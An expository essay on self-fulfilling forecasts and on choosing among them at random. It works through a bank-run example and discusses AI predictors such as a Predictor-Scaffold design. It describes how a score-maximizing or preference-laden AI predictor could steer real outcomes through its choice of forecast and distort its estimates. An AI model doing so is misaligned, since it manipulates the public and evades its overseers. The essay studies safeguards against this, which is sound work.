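# Choosing at random among self-fulfilling forecasts

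## Why a predictor can have several correct forecasts to choose from

A self-fulfilling forecast is a public forecast that is still correct after people have heard it and acted on it. Forecasts of elections, prices, traffic and bank failures reach the people whose behaviour they describe, who may then behave differently. Researchers call a forecast performative when it influences the event it forecasts. Some events have only one forecast that would come true if announced, but others have several, and even complete knowledge of the world would not determine which one to announce. The forecaster has to choose, and that choice also determines the outcome. One proposed remedy is to choose at random.

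### The reaction function

Suppose a forecaster publicly announces a probability p for an event that either happens or does not. The reaction function f gives the event's probability after the announcement, f(p). If nobody reacts, f is constant and the forecaster only has to find its value. If people react, f(p) varies with p, and an announcement is correct only where f(p) = p. From here on, "self-fulfilling forecast" means any such p, which mathematicians call a fixed point of f. This meaning is a little broader than the everyday one, since it includes the correct forecast of an event that announcements don't affect.

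Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give an example with three fixed points. A newspaper publishes an AI system's forecast of whether a certain bank will suffer a run, and readers consult the forecast when they decide whether to withdraw their money. The probability of a run after the announcement p is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

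Everything after the first p is the error that printing the forecast causes. If the newspaper prints 0.3, the probability of a run becomes 0.246, so the printed figure is too high. The error is zero at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so the newspaper would be right to print any of these three figures about the same bank, with the same finances, on the same morning.

### When a correct forecast exists, and when there is only one

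Scholars once disagreed about whether a public forecast of a social event could be correct at all. Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that an economic forecast published with authority would cause activity that invalidated it. Two papers answered this objection in 1954. *The Predictability of Social Events*, by Grunberg and Modigliani, studied prices, and a paper by Herbert Simon studied election forecasts, which may draw voters to the predicted winner or to the predicted loser. Both papers rely on the observation that a self-fulfilling forecast exists if f is continuous, meaning that a small change in the announcement makes only a small change in the outcome.

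*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) illustrates the argument with a pencil and a square. The horizontal side is the announced probability, the vertical side is the resulting one, and the two are equal on the diagonal. Anyone who draws the graph of f from the left edge to the right edge, without lifting the pencil or leaving the square, has to touch the diagonal. For forecasts over more than two outcomes, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same result. Continuity matters because a graph with a jump can skip the diagonal. For example, if announcements below 0.5 lead to a probability of 0.8 and all others lead to 0.2, no announcement is correct.

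*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) points out that the proofs of the 1954 result show that a correct public forecast exists, but not how to find it. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) adds that the forecaster would have to know the whole reaction function, including how far the public believes forecasts, because a different degree of belief gives a different correct forecast. There may also be several correct forecasts for the same reaction function, because its graph must meet the diagonal, where the outcome equals the forecast, at least once but can cross it again.

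The function f has exactly one fixed point if its Lipschitz constant L is below 1. L is the smallest number such that |f(p) − f(r)| ≤ L|p − r| for every pair of announcements p and r. For a smooth f, it is the steepest slope, ignoring sign. If p and r are both fixed points, then |p − r| = |f(p) − f(r)| ≤ L|p − r|, which is possible with L below 1 only if p and r are equal. Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists. So if every change in the announcement moves the outcome by less than the change itself, only one announcement is correct.

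The condition is stricter than it needs to be. A continuous f that slopes downward has exactly one fixed point however steep it is, because a falling line can cross a rising diagonal only once. Traffic forecasts are like this, because drivers crowd onto a road when they hear it is clear. Between two fixed points, f must rise by exactly as much as p does, so the announcement must move the outcome one for one on average. This requires people who do what they expect others to do. Palacio-Vera calls them "trackers", calls people who do the reverse "hermits", and uses bank runs as the typical case of a group of trackers. A depositor who expects the others to withdraw has good reason to withdraw first. In the newspaper example, the slope of f reaches about 1.25 near p = 0.53, so the uniqueness condition fails there.

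### Stable and unstable fixed points

Suppose the newspaper prints a forecast, observes the resulting probability of a run, prints that as its next forecast, and repeats this. If it starts at 0.5, the next forecasts are 0.476, 0.446, 0.410 and 0.367, and they keep falling towards 0.1. If it starts at 0.7, the next forecasts are 0.718, 0.738 and 0.759, and they keep rising towards 0.9. Both sequences move away from the self-fulfilling forecast of 0.6, which lies between them.

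Close to a fixed point, each round of re-forecasting multiplies the remaining distance to it by roughly the slope of f there. The fixed point is stable if the slope is between −1 and 1, because the distance shrinks, and unstable if the slope is beyond that range, because the distance grows. The set of starting forecasts that lead to a given fixed point is its basin of attraction.

| Self-fulfilling forecast | Slope of f | Type | Basin of attraction |
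|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 − 1.5(−0.5)(−0.8) = 0.4 | stable | from 0 up to, but not including, 0.6 |
| 0.6 | 1 − 1.5(0.5)(−0.3) = 1.225 | unstable | 0.6 alone |
| 0.9 | 1 − 1.5(0.8)(0.3) = 0.64 | stable | everything above 0.6 |

A forecast that starts 0.01 away from 0.1 is 0.004 away after one round, but one that starts 0.01 away from 0.6 is more than 0.02 away after four rounds.

A newspaper that prints the unstable forecast of 0.6 once and never revises it is exactly as accurate as one that prints 0.1, but a forecaster who arrives at an answer by trial and revision will practically never end up at 0.6. One way to choose a forecast is therefore to revise until the figures settle and announce the result. Oesterheld and colleagues see some merit in such procedures, since the fixed point then depends on accidents such as the starting value and not on anyone's effort to reach a particular one.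 However, a person free to set the starting value could still steer the outcome by setting it above or below an unstable fixed point. In an example from Heitzig (2026), *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 are all self-fulfilling. The slopes at these values are about 0.49, 1.17 and 0.79, so 0.8 is the unstable threshold. Revision that starts from 0.4, the chance of success if the founder gets no answer, ends at 0.1, and no revision that starts below 0.8 can reach 0.9.

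### What the score settles and what it leaves open

Perhaps the forecaster's incentives could decide the matter. The usual way to reward a probability forecast is a proper scoring rule, under which reporting one's true belief gives the best expected score, provided the forecast does not affect the event. The logarithmic rule is a standard example, and it is also, with the sign reversed, the loss that developers minimize when they train large language models. The forecaster receives ln p if the event happens and ln(1 − p) if it does not. If the true probability is q, the expected score is

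q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p),

which is highest at p = q. With q = 0.3, for instance, a report of 0.3 earns −0.611 on average and a report of 0.5 earns −0.693.

When the forecast is self-fulfilling, q equals p, and the expected score becomes p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p). This is minus the entropy of the forecast, a measure of uncertainty that is largest at 0.5 and falls to zero at 0 and 1. Even a forecaster who is certain to be well calibrated therefore scores higher when the event is easier to predict. In the bank example, 0.6 has an expected score of −0.673, while 0.1 and 0.9 both have −0.325. A forecaster who compares the three fixed points by score will discard 0.6, but 0.1 (a run is unlikely) and 0.9 (a run is likely) are tied.

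The tie arises because the logarithmic rule treats the event and its absence alike, and the common quadratic rule produces it too. An asymmetric rule would break the tie, but that would not help. Suppose the forecaster also receives a bonus of 1 whenever a run happens. The rule is still proper, because a forecaster with no influence over the run cannot affect the bonus. A forecaster with influence expects 0.575 from announcing 0.9 and −0.225 from announcing 0.1. If the bonus is given for the bank's survival instead, the ranking reverses. Oesterheld and colleagues show more generally that the highest-scoring fixed point of a yes-or-no question is always the lowest or the highest one. Propriety does not determine which, so a designer who breaks the tie through the scoring rule is choosing whether to favor a run or the bank's survival.

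All this assumes that the forecaster considers only fixed points, which a plain maximizer of expected score would not do. Slightly exaggerating a forecast at a fixed point barely reduces its accuracy, but shifts the event's probability enough to make the event noticeably more predictable. For the logarithmic rule, the net gain per unit of change in p is f′(p) ln(p/(1 − p)), where f′ is the slope of f. This is zero only if the slope is zero or p is 0.5. In the bank example, the best-scoring announcement is about 0.973. The probability of a run is then about 0.937, so the announcement is false, yet its expected score of −0.252 is higher than that of any fixed point. The best announcement on the low side, about 0.055, has an expected score of only −0.301. Free maximization would therefore break the tie in favour of the run only because of the shape of f near its two ends.

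Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions about how reaction functions vary, the score-maximizing report is almost never a fixed point. In their simulations with five possible outcomes, random linear reaction functions and the quadratic rule, the Euclidean distance between the best-scoring report and the true distribution averaged 0.10. For yes-or-no questions, they construct special scoring rules that bring the best report as close to a fixed point as one likes, but the stakes under these rules vary enormously between one probability and another. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can do this. A designer who wants self-fulfilling forecasts has to ask for them directly, for example by computing f and searching for its fixed points. That search returns 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 without choosing among them.

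### Who breaks the tie

Whoever breaks the tie between the forecasts also chooses the outcome. If the predictor does, even a slight preference for one kind of world, acquired by accident in training, can decide whether the bank faces a 10 per cent or a 90 per cent chance of a run. Acting on that preference wouldn't lower the predictor's score, and its track record wouldn't reveal the preference, since either forecast is correct once announced.

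In two recent proposals for AI systems that only predict and have no goals of their own, the design must settle this choice. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, divide the system in two. A trained Predictor estimates probabilities, and surrounding code, the Scaffold, selects what to release. For each candidate answer p, the Predictor supplies f(p), the probability the event would have if the system released p. Each of these estimates has a single right value given the data, so the ambiguity appears only when the Scaffold has to release one number. Bengio and colleagues want that number to satisfy f(p) = p where possible, and they note that several numbers may do so, or none.

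This division keeps the choice out of the Predictor's training, which is a gain if it holds up in practice, but the choice still has to be made. Heitzig argues that any rule a system uses to select among self-consistent answers gives it discretion, which a capable system could learn to use to steer towards outcomes it favours. Bengio and colleagues would have the Scaffold follow explicit criteria that people can audit, while Heitzig would report a set of probabilities instead of selecting one. Another option is to choose at random.

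## What a random draw takes away from the predictor and what it leaves

To choose at random in the bank example, the forecaster first computes the three self-fulfilling forecasts, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Someone then assigns each a probability, say one third. A random device draws one of the three according to these probabilities, and the newspaper prints it. This probability distribution over self-fulfilling forecasts is called the selection measure. Equal probabilities are used here only as an illustration, and which ones to use is a separate question.

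### The argument for a draw

The argument has three premises:

1. Every candidate is self-fulfilling for the audience that will read it.
2. Whoever sets the selection measure does so without regard to what the predictor prefers.
3. The newspaper prints the drawn forecast unchanged.

The predictor's preferences carry no information about which outcome occurs, because they don't enter into the probability of a run. Let μ(p) be the weight on candidate p, meaning the chance that the device picks it, and let f(p) be the chance of a run once the newspaper has printed p. Before the draw, the probability of a run is the sum of μ(p)f(p) over all the candidates. Since f(p) = p for every candidate, this equals the sum of μ(p)p. With equal weights, it is (0.1 + 0.6 + 0.9)/3, or about 0.533.

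A device that picked any number between 0 and 1 at random would also be free of the predictor's preferences, but nearly all its forecasts would be false. Restricting the draw to self-fulfilling forecasts makes the result worth publishing. The list of candidates must also be complete, or any gaps in it must be unrelated to the predictor's preferences. By leaving 0.1 off the list, a predictor could raise the probability of a run from 0.533 to 0.75 without tampering with the device.

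### Independence and influence

The property that the argument establishes is a conditional independence. Write Y = 1 if the run happens and θ for the predictor's preferences. The outcome is independent of the preferences, given the reaction function, if

Pr(Y = 1 | θ, f) = Pr(Y = 1 | f) for every θ.

In other words, someone who already knows how the public reacts to forecasts could not predict the outcome any better by learning the predictor's preferences. The condition "given f" is necessary because preferences and reactions may have a common cause. For example, a panicky decade might leave depositors nervous, and training on data from that decade might make a predictor prefer bank runs. The predictor's preference would then be evidence about the chance of a run even if the predictor had never steered the outcome.

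The probability of a run is 0.9 if a predictor that favours runs chooses among the fixed points, and 0.1 if the predictor favours the bank's survival. With an equal draw, it is 0.533 for either predictor. The difference grows when one predictor answers many questions. Across a hundred similar banks that do not affect one another, a predictor that chooses for itself will produce about 90 runs or about 10, depending on which outcome it favours. A separate draw for each bank produces about 53, and between 43 and 63 in 95 per cent of cases. The draws prevent a single hidden preference from pushing all hundred outcomes the same way.

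A random draw discards the predictor's good preferences along with its bad ones. If all that matters is avoiding a run, and the predictor favours survival with probability a, letting it choose gives a run probability of 0.9 − 0.8a. This is lower than the draw's 0.533 when a is above about 0.46, so someone who thinks the predictor probably has benign preferences would expect fewer runs without the draw. The case for drawing is strongest for people who cannot estimate a, or who worry more about many failures at once than about the average number.

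Independence is also different from having no influence. Printing 0.9 instead of 0.1 still raises the chance of a run by 80 percentage points, whoever or whatever selected the figure. Heitzig argues for removing the predictor's choice but not this influence, because people consult a predictor in order to act on its answer. A random draw is also meant to remove the choice, but it keeps the answer to a single number.

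The device can therefore pick a bad forecast. With equal weights, the newspaper has a one in three chance of printing 0.9 and setting off a probable run. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons to doubt that self-fulfilling forecasts are mostly harmless, even though people who hear that their plans will end in disaster tend to change them and so make the forecast fail. First, a forecast only has to look good to the people who hear it, and people judge complicated futures badly. Second, some forecasts come true although everyone dislikes them, because each person does best by going along. Shareholders who hear that a price will fall are better off selling, and their sales make it fall. Bank runs work the same way, so the public's reaction will not keep 0.9 off the list. Excluding it would take a separate screening step with its own standard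 of harm.

Hubinger and colleagues also worry that the outcomes that are easiest to predict, and so score best, may not be good ones, since dead people are easier to predict than living ones. A random draw does address this worry if the list of self-fulfilling forecasts is complete and the weights ignore predictability, because the predictor then has no way to favor predictable outcomes.

### Readers who know about the draw

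The reaction function in the bank example describes readers who take the printed figure as an ordinary forecast. If the newspaper tells them that a random device selected it, they may trust it less. Suppose that the probability of a run then ends up 20 per cent of the way from f(p) to 0.3, a baseline for readers who ignore the forecast. The reaction function becomes

0.8f(p) + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.8f(p) + 0.06.

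None of the old candidates is self-fulfilling for these readers. If the newspaper prints 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, the probability of a run is 0.14, 0.54 or 0.78 respectively. The new function has only one fixed point, near 0.17, so the forecaster has no candidates to choose between. Even much less distrust would change the candidates. With a shift of 4 per cent, the fixed points are about 0.11, 0.69 and 0.80. The upper two merge at about 4.7 per cent and disappear above that. The forecaster therefore has to compute the candidates for an audience that knows about the draw.

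Readers might discount a randomly drawn forecast, although in one sense they have no reason to, because the device selects only among figures that are each correct if people react to them in the usual way. A depositor's best decision depends on what other depositors do, and she cannot be sure that they also see no reason to discount the forecast.

Economists have studied a closely related problem using "sunspots", random signals that have no bearing on an economy's fundamentals but may still coordinate what people do. In *Strategic uncertainty and the power of extrinsic signals*, Arifovic and Jiang (2019) had laboratory participants play a bank-run game in which everyone saw such a signal. In theory, all three versions of the game had an equilibrium in which people follow the signal, but participants responded strongly to it in only one. The versions differed in strategic uncertainty, or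 how hard it was to guess what others would do. *Do Sunspots Matter* describes a similar experiment in which the signals look very much like drawn forecasts, since they were random public announcements that predicted how withdrawals would turn out. That experiment varied the minimum share of depositors who had to leave their money in before waiting paid more than withdrawing. In slides on a study of larger groups, Arifovic (2019) adds that such announcements must use meaningful language to coordinate people.

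These games are only a rough guide, because their signals did not come from a predictor with a record of being right, which people might trust more. Still, they suggest that people may not react to a randomly drawn forecast as they would to any other. Whether an announcement changes a group's behavior can depend on the stakes and on what each member expects the others to do.

The audience's reaction may also depend on the selection measure, which can make the problem circular. Suppose readers apply the 20 per cent discount only when the newspaper has drawn from several candidates. With full trust there are three candidates, so the newspaper must draw. But the draw triggers the discount, which leaves 0.17 as the only candidate, so there is nothing to draw. Readers then trust the forecast fully, and 0.17 is false because f(0.17) is about 0.137. No draw among several candidates satisfies all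 the conditions here. In general, if f_μ is the reaction of an audience that knows the selection measure μ, then μ must put all its weight on forecasts with f_μ(p) = p, and there may be no such μ with more than one candidate. The newspaper could escape the circle by telling readers once and for all that its forecasts come from a procedure that draws whenever it has to. If readers then discount everything the procedure produces, 0.17 is correct even though no draw took place.

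If the newspaper hid the draw, the original three candidates would remain, but only until somebody found out. Until then, nobody outside the newspaper could check the device.

A draw makes the reaction function somewhat easier to learn. When people choose which forecast to print, their choice may be correlated with other things that affect the outcome, such as rumours that reached both the editor and the depositors. Heitzig notes that a predictor need not worry about this if hypothetical reports come to it from outside. A random device supplies reports this way, so a record of drawn forecasts and their outcomes resembles data from a randomized trial. The record still covers only the figures the newspaper printed. It can show that forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are each about right, but not how people would react to the figures in between, where a missing candidate might lie. Heitzig lists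 estimating reactions to reports that nobody has made as an open problem.

### Keeping the weights away from the score

Suppose that training rewards a predictor for its expected score and that the predictor also controls the weights. Let G(p) be the expected score of a forecast p that is correct. Under the logarithmic rule, G is −0.325 at 0.1 and 0.9, and −0.673 at 0.6. The expected score of the whole draw is the sum of μ(p)G(p), a weighted average of the candidates' scores. With equal weights this is

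(−0.325 − 0.673 − 0.325)/3 = −0.441.

A weighted average can't exceed its largest term, so the predictor does best by putting all the weight on the best-scoring candidates, for an expected score of −0.325. Because the average is linear in the weights, each percentage point of weight moved from 0.6 to either of the other two candidates adds the same amount, about 0.0035, to the expected score, so there is no point at which the predictor would do better to stop before 0.6 has no weight left.

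Once 0.6 has lost all its weight, 0.1 and 0.9 are still tied, and the slightest preference can decide between them. Letting a predictor trained on its score set the weights therefore brings back the problem that the draw was meant to solve.

Switching to another strictly proper scoring rule, meaning one under which only reporting the true belief maximizes the expected score, would not make the predictor indifferent among all three candidates. The function G is strictly convex for every such rule. Its graph curves upward everywhere, so it can take the same value at two points but not at three. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a related result for any number of outcomes: if a fixed point is a weighted average of other fixed points, at least one of those others scores higher.

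Oesterheld and colleagues compare the forecaster with a rival who knows and reports f(p), the probability that results from publishing the forecast p. Regret is the amount by which the rival's score exceeds the forecaster's. A self-fulfilling forecast already equals f(p), so its regret is zero whether it is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9. A predictor trained to minimize regret therefore neither gains nor loses by shifting weight from one candidate to another, and a preference picked up elsewhere in training could still decide the outcome.

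The weights and the device therefore have to be separate from whatever is trained on the score. The division between a trained Predictor and a separate Scaffold allows this. Heitzig uses the same division for his set-valued reports and adds a condition that also applies to a draw. Training may adjust the network according to how well it predicted the outcome of the report people saw, but not according to which fixed point the separate code reached. Otherwise, the network could learn to make some fixed points more likely.

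Separating the device from the network's training is not quite enough, because developers also select among finished models. Suppose they compare two versions by average score, and a flaw makes one version miss the candidate 0.6. The flawed version draws from 0.1 and 0.9 and averages −0.325, while the sound version averages −0.441, so developers who choose by score will keep the flawed one. They would avoid this by comparing how accurately each version estimates f for the same set of announcements.

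### Printing the drawn forecast unchanged

A predictor that maximizes its score should not be able to edit the forecast after the draw, because it would almost never leave a self-fulfilling forecast unchanged. In the bank example, it would publish 0.973, its best-scoring announcement, whichever candidate the device picked, so the draw would make no difference. Allowing only small edits would reduce the damage, but each edit would still push the outcome in the more predictable direction, down from 0.1 and up from 0.6 or 0.9.

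One might suspect that this happens only because the bank has several fixed points. Oesterheld and colleagues rule that out in their first proposition. For any strictly proper scoring rule and any probability strictly between 0 and 1, they construct a reaction function that has this probability as its only fixed point and nevertheless gives some other report a higher expected score. The function moves every announcement part of the way towards the fixed point. With 0.6 as the fixed point and a pull of one tenth, for instance, it is

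f(p) = 0.9p + 0.06.

Announcing 0.6 is correct and scores −0.673 under the logarithmic rule. Announcing 0.9 leads to a probability of 0.87, so it is false, but it scores about −0.391. The proof starts with the case where nothing pulls the probability toward 0.6, so every announcement comes true. Strict convexity guarantees that some announcement then scores higher than 0.6 does. A slight pull changes the scores only slightly, so that announcement still scores higher even though only 0.6 is now correct.

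The result that the best-scoring report is almost never a fixed point applies to reaction functions that vary smoothly and at random, for example according to a Gaussian process, a standard model of random curves. For a fixed point to be the best report on a yes-or-no question, the reaction function's slope there would have to be zero, or the fixed point would have to lie at the lowest point of G. A random curve has zero probability of meeting either condition. We can therefore safely assume that a score-maximizer with access to the drawn figure will change it, so the figure should go from the device to the public through code that the predictor cannot alter.

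### Training that leads to self-fulfilling forecasts

Even if the predictor only supplies estimates, its training matters, because a network that has learned to raise its score by influencing events might distort the estimates from which the forecaster computes the list. The logarithmic rule shows where the distortion comes from. If the announcement p rises slightly, the expected score changes at the rate

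(f(p) − p)/(p(1 − p)) + f′(p) ln(p/(1 − p)).

The first term is the gain in accuracy, which is zero at the fixed points and elsewhere pushes p towards f(p). The second term is the gain from changing the event. At an announcement of 0.7 in the bank example, the first term is about 0.09 and the second about 0.95, so a predictor that follows the whole expression is responding mostly to its influence on depositors.

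Treutlein and Hudson's *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* examines training methods that leave out the second term. A stop-gradient tells the training software to treat some quantity, here f(p), as a constant when it calculates how to improve the score. The predictor adjusts its forecast to match the event, but the calculation ignores how the event changes in response.

Several familiar procedures have this property. The newspaper that prints each resulting probability as its next forecast is doing repeated risk minimization, which converges to the fixed point from any start if the Lipschitz constant of f is below 1. Repeated gradient ascent instead takes many small steps in the direction of the first term. Ordinary online training, which adjusts the model's parameters after each forecast according to whether the event happened, does the same on average. Training for low regret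 also works, in the sense that, under some technical conditions, average regret goes to zero exactly when average error does. This can happen even if the forecasts keep switching between fixed points, so a predictor whose forecasts came from a fresh draw each day would pass the test.

In Treutlein and Hudson's model of a prediction market, the public forecast is a weighted average of the traders' predictions, and each trader receives a score for accuracy. A trader with a small weight can barely move the average, so accuracy is nearly all that matters to that trader, and the market's equilibrium also lies near a fixed point.

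Other common methods restore the missing term. Policy gradients, a technique from reinforcement learning, sample forecasts and reinforce those that score well, even when they do so by influencing the event. Learning a table of average scores for different forecasts and picking the highest entry has the same result. So does searching over training settings and keeping those with the best accumulated score, even if every training run uses a stop-gradient. Treutlein and Hudson add that in new situations a model may optimize a different objective from the one its training rewarded.

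When a method does lead to a fixed point, the starting value determines which one, as it does when the newspaper keeps revising its forecast. This is a weaker safeguard than a random draw. A large model starts from whatever forecast earlier training has inclined it to make, and the same training may have given it its preferences, so the starting forecast could easily be correlated with those preferences. A draw replaces this unknown dependence with probabilities that someone has specified, but it requires a list of all the fixed points, and a training run finds only one. Developers can combine the two approaches by using a stop-gradient method to train the estimates of f, having separate code search those estimates for every fixed point, and letting the random device choose among them.

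### Where the proposal comes from

Writing on oracle AI, meaning AI systems that only answer questions, mentions random choice mostly in passing. In their January 2023 post on stop-gradients, Treutlein and Hudson write that a predictor trained this way could be safer "if randomly chosen fixed points are likely safe". Shortly before, they had suggested that an AI that picked a fixed point at random might be less dangerous than one that picked by score, although it would still have to optimize to find one.

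*Underspecification of Oracle AI*, which the same two researchers signed as Rubi and Johannes, gives an example with two self-fulfilling answers, an 80 per cent chance of A and a 30 per cent chance of A. A score-maximizer gives the first, which earns −0.500 under the logarithmic rule against −0.611 for the second. A predictor that only reports its honest estimates has no preference between the two and needs some other tiebreaker. A random draw could serve as the tiebreaker, but the post does not propose one. Rubi and Johannes expect that a predictor concerned only with its current question would probably output the first fixed point it found or, if it knew of several, the one with the highest expected accuracy.

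Hubinger and colleagues use a random number generator for a different purpose. People would commit to ignoring the predictor's output whenever the generator produced a certain number, then ask the predictor what happens in a world where that number came up. This removes the forecast's influence, whereas a random draw among self-fulfilling forecasts leaves that influence in place and removes the predictor's choice among them. Hubinger and colleagues note that their scheme works only if the predictor believes the number was truly random, and that it may suspect someone has tampered with the generator. A draw would have a similar problem, except that the public would have to trust the device, because public suspicion would change the reaction function.

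None of these authors specifies a selection measure, says who should operate the device, or computes the candidate forecasts for an audience that knows one will be drawn at random. No worked-out version of the proposal appears to have been published.

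## Drawing from a finite list of self-fulfilling forecasts

An instruction to choose at random leaves open how likely each choice should be. With uncountably many candidates it is hard even to say what equal chances would mean, but three candidates are enough to show how much depends on the weights. In the bank example, reasonable selection measures put the probability of a run anywhere from 0.42 to 0.533:

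| Weighting | Weight on 0.1 | Weight on 0.6 | Weight on 0.9 | Probability of a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal over all candidates | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.533 |
| Equal over stable candidates | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0.5 |
| By basin of attraction, uniform start | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.42 |
| By basin of attraction, arcsine start | 0.564 | 0 | 0.436 | 0.449 |

### What each weighting presupposes

Equal weights are justified by symmetry, since each candidate is correct if the newspaper prints it and nobody has offered a reason to prefer one. The rule depends only on the list, so it has no parameters to adjust. But it assumes that the entries on the list are the right things to count, and it gives a third of the weight to 0.6, a fragile forecast.

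Suppose the forecaster has underestimated f by 0.01 everywhere. The first printed figure is then off by one percentage point, whichever candidate the newspaper prints. If the newspaper then prints revised forecasts, a series that began at 0.1 settles near 0.118, and one that began at 0.9 settles near 0.925. A series that began at 0.6 continues with 0.61, 0.622 and 0.637 and also ends near 0.925. Drawing only from the stable points avoids this large drift. The restriction makes sense if the newspaper or rival forecasters will publish updates. If nobody will revise the forecast, the instability of 0.6 is no reason to exclude it.

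Unstable points take up even more of the weight on longer lists. If f rises throughout and crosses the diagonal cleanly each time, stable and unstable points alternate. A list with ten stable points then has nine unstable ones, so equal weighting puts 9/19 of the weight on forecasts that would not survive revision.

Equal weights on the stable points still give the same probability to a forecast that almost every starting value leads to and one that hardly any does. Basin weights instead give each stable forecast the probability that a random starting value leads to it. The newspaper picks a starting forecast at random, revises it in private until it stops changing, and prints the result. If the starting forecast is drawn uniformly, the newspaper prints 0.1 with a probability of 60 per cent, because all starting values below the threshold of 0.6 lead there. This method makes sense only if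 the path of revision is meaningful, for example because it resembles how forecasts and readers would adjust to each other anyway.

The three rules can differ much more than they do for the bank. In Heitzig's startup example, the self-fulfilling forecasts are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, and 0.8 is unstable. The founder's chance of success is 60 per cent with equal weights on all three forecasts and 50 per cent with equal weights on the two stable ones. With basin weights from a uniform start, it is 26 per cent, because four fifths of the starting values lead to 0.1.

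### Where the revision starts

Basin weights depend on the distribution of starting forecasts, and the uniform distribution is not the only natural one. It treats a change from 0.01 to 0.02 like a change from 0.50 to 0.51, although the former doubles the risk. Statisticians who want a neutral distribution for an unknown probability often use the arcsine distribution instead, which puts more weight near 0 and 1. Its density is 1/(π√(p(1 − p))), and the share of it that lies below p is

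(2/π) arcsin √p.

At p = 0.6 this is about 0.564, so the lower basin's weight falls slightly and the probability of a run rises from 0.42 to 0.449. Other starting distributions make a larger difference. If the newspaper always starts from 0.3, which is the chance of a run when readers ignore the forecast, it always ends at 0.1 and no draw takes place. Someone free to choose the starting distribution could produce any weights on 0.1 and 0.9.

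Game theorists have found the same dependence on the starting distribution. *Swim till You Sink* (2024) proposes treating a game as a map from a distribution over starting points to a distribution over the states where play ends up. Likewise, the bank's reaction function determines basin weights only once a starting distribution is given. In *Basins of Attraction in Two-Player Random Ordinal Potential Games*, Collevecchio, Mimun and colleagues (2024) calculate the expected size of each equilibrium's basin when players have many actions and the game is drawn at random from a class in which play always settles.

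In *Why Learning Doesn't Add Up*, the outcome depends on both the learning rule and the starting forecast. For one bank, the rule hardly matters. A newspaper that moves its forecast half the way to f(p) each time takes longer to settle, but it ends at the same forecast because the dividing line between starting forecasts is still 0.6. With several related questions, the rule can change which forecasts the newspaper settles on.

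### Duplicates and tolerance

Equal weighting is sensitive to candidates that lie close together. Suppose that f runs so near the diagonal around 0.9 that it crosses at 0.89, 0.90 and 0.91 instead of at 0.90 alone. Depositors behave in practically the same way as before, but the list now has five entries, and equal weighting raises the probability of a run from 0.533 to

(0.1 + 0.6 + 0.89 + 0.90 + 0.91)/5 = 0.68.

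Records of past runs would rarely be enough to tell which list is right, because distinguishing a true probability of 0.90 from one of 0.91 at the usual two standard errors takes about 3,600 independent cases. Leaving out the unstable points does not solve the problem, because 0.89 and 0.91 are both stable and the probability of a run still rises from 0.5 to 0.633. With basin weights, the probability barely changes, from 0.42 to 0.418, because the new candidates divide the old basin between them.

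Rounding produces duplicates even when f has only three fixed points. Suppose the newspaper prints whole percentages and accepts any forecast that is within half a percentage point of the outcome. In the original bank example, nine forecasts pass: 0.10, the five from 0.58 to 0.62, and the three from 0.89 to 0.91. Weighting these nine equally gives a run probability of 0.644 and puts more than half of the draws near the unstable point. If f has slope s at a fixed point, an error allowance of ε admits forecasts up to roughly ε/|1 − s| away, so the fixed points where the slope is closest to 1 have the most duplicates.

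The obvious fix is to group candidates that lie within some tolerance of each other, draw a group, and then draw a member of that group. The forecast has to be a member rather than the group's average because an average of fixed points need not be a fixed point. With a tolerance of 0.02, the five-entry list becomes three groups and the probability of a run returns to 0.533. But the tolerance alone doesn't always determine the groups. At a tolerance of 0.015, 0.90 is close enough to both 0.89 and 0.91, but those two are too far apart, so the rule must also specify whether all three belong in one group.

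The tolerance also sets the weights. If chains count and the tolerance is 0.3, the forecast of 0.6 joins the upper group and the probability of a run falls to about 0.46. Anyone who may pick the tolerance after seeing the list can choose whether that probability is 0.68, 0.533 or 0.46, which is the kind of discretion the draw was supposed to remove. The publisher should set the tolerance before anyone computes the candidates, and should use the same value for every question.

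Printing precision offers a principled way to set the tolerance. If a newspaper prints to the nearest five percentage points, 0.89, 0.90 and 0.91 all appear as 90 per cent, so readers cannot react differently to them. This justifies a tolerance about as large as the printing step, but not one that merges 0.6 with 0.9. Some arbitrariness remains at the edges, because 0.87 and 0.88 round to different figures. Heitzig makes a similar connection for set-valued answers, where a single parameter controls both how finely the system reports a set and how closely announcing that set reproduces it.

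### Linked questions need one draw

Suppose the newspaper covers two banks that lend to each other, and depositors at both banks react to the average of the two printed forecasts. If that average is m, each bank faces a run with probability f(m). Both forecasts are then correct only if they are equal, so there are three consistent pairs: both 0.1, both 0.6 or both 0.9.

If the newspaper chooses only between the two stable pairs but tosses a separate fair coin for each bank, the results differ half the time. When they differ, the newspaper prints 0.1 for one bank and 0.9 for the other. The average forecast is then 0.5, and each bank actually faces a run with probability 0.476. Both forecasts are badly wrong, although each came from a list of figures that can be right. With ten banks linked this way, ten separate coins all agree only once in 512 tries on average. A single toss for the whole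 group always yields a consistent set.

A single draw therefore has to cover all the questions whose answers affect one another. For two unrelated banks, a joint draw changes nothing, because all nine pairs of candidates are consistent, and drawing one of the nine pairs with equal probability is the same as drawing one of three forecasts for each bank separately with equal probability. The mistake to avoid is drawing separately for questions that are linked.

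Joint draws give less protection than separate ones. Separate draws for a hundred unrelated banks lead to about 53 runs, with little variation. If the hundred banks are linked through the average forecast, a fair joint draw between the stable answers leads to either about 10 runs or about 90. The predictor's preferences don't affect which happens, but a single toss now moves every bank in the same direction.

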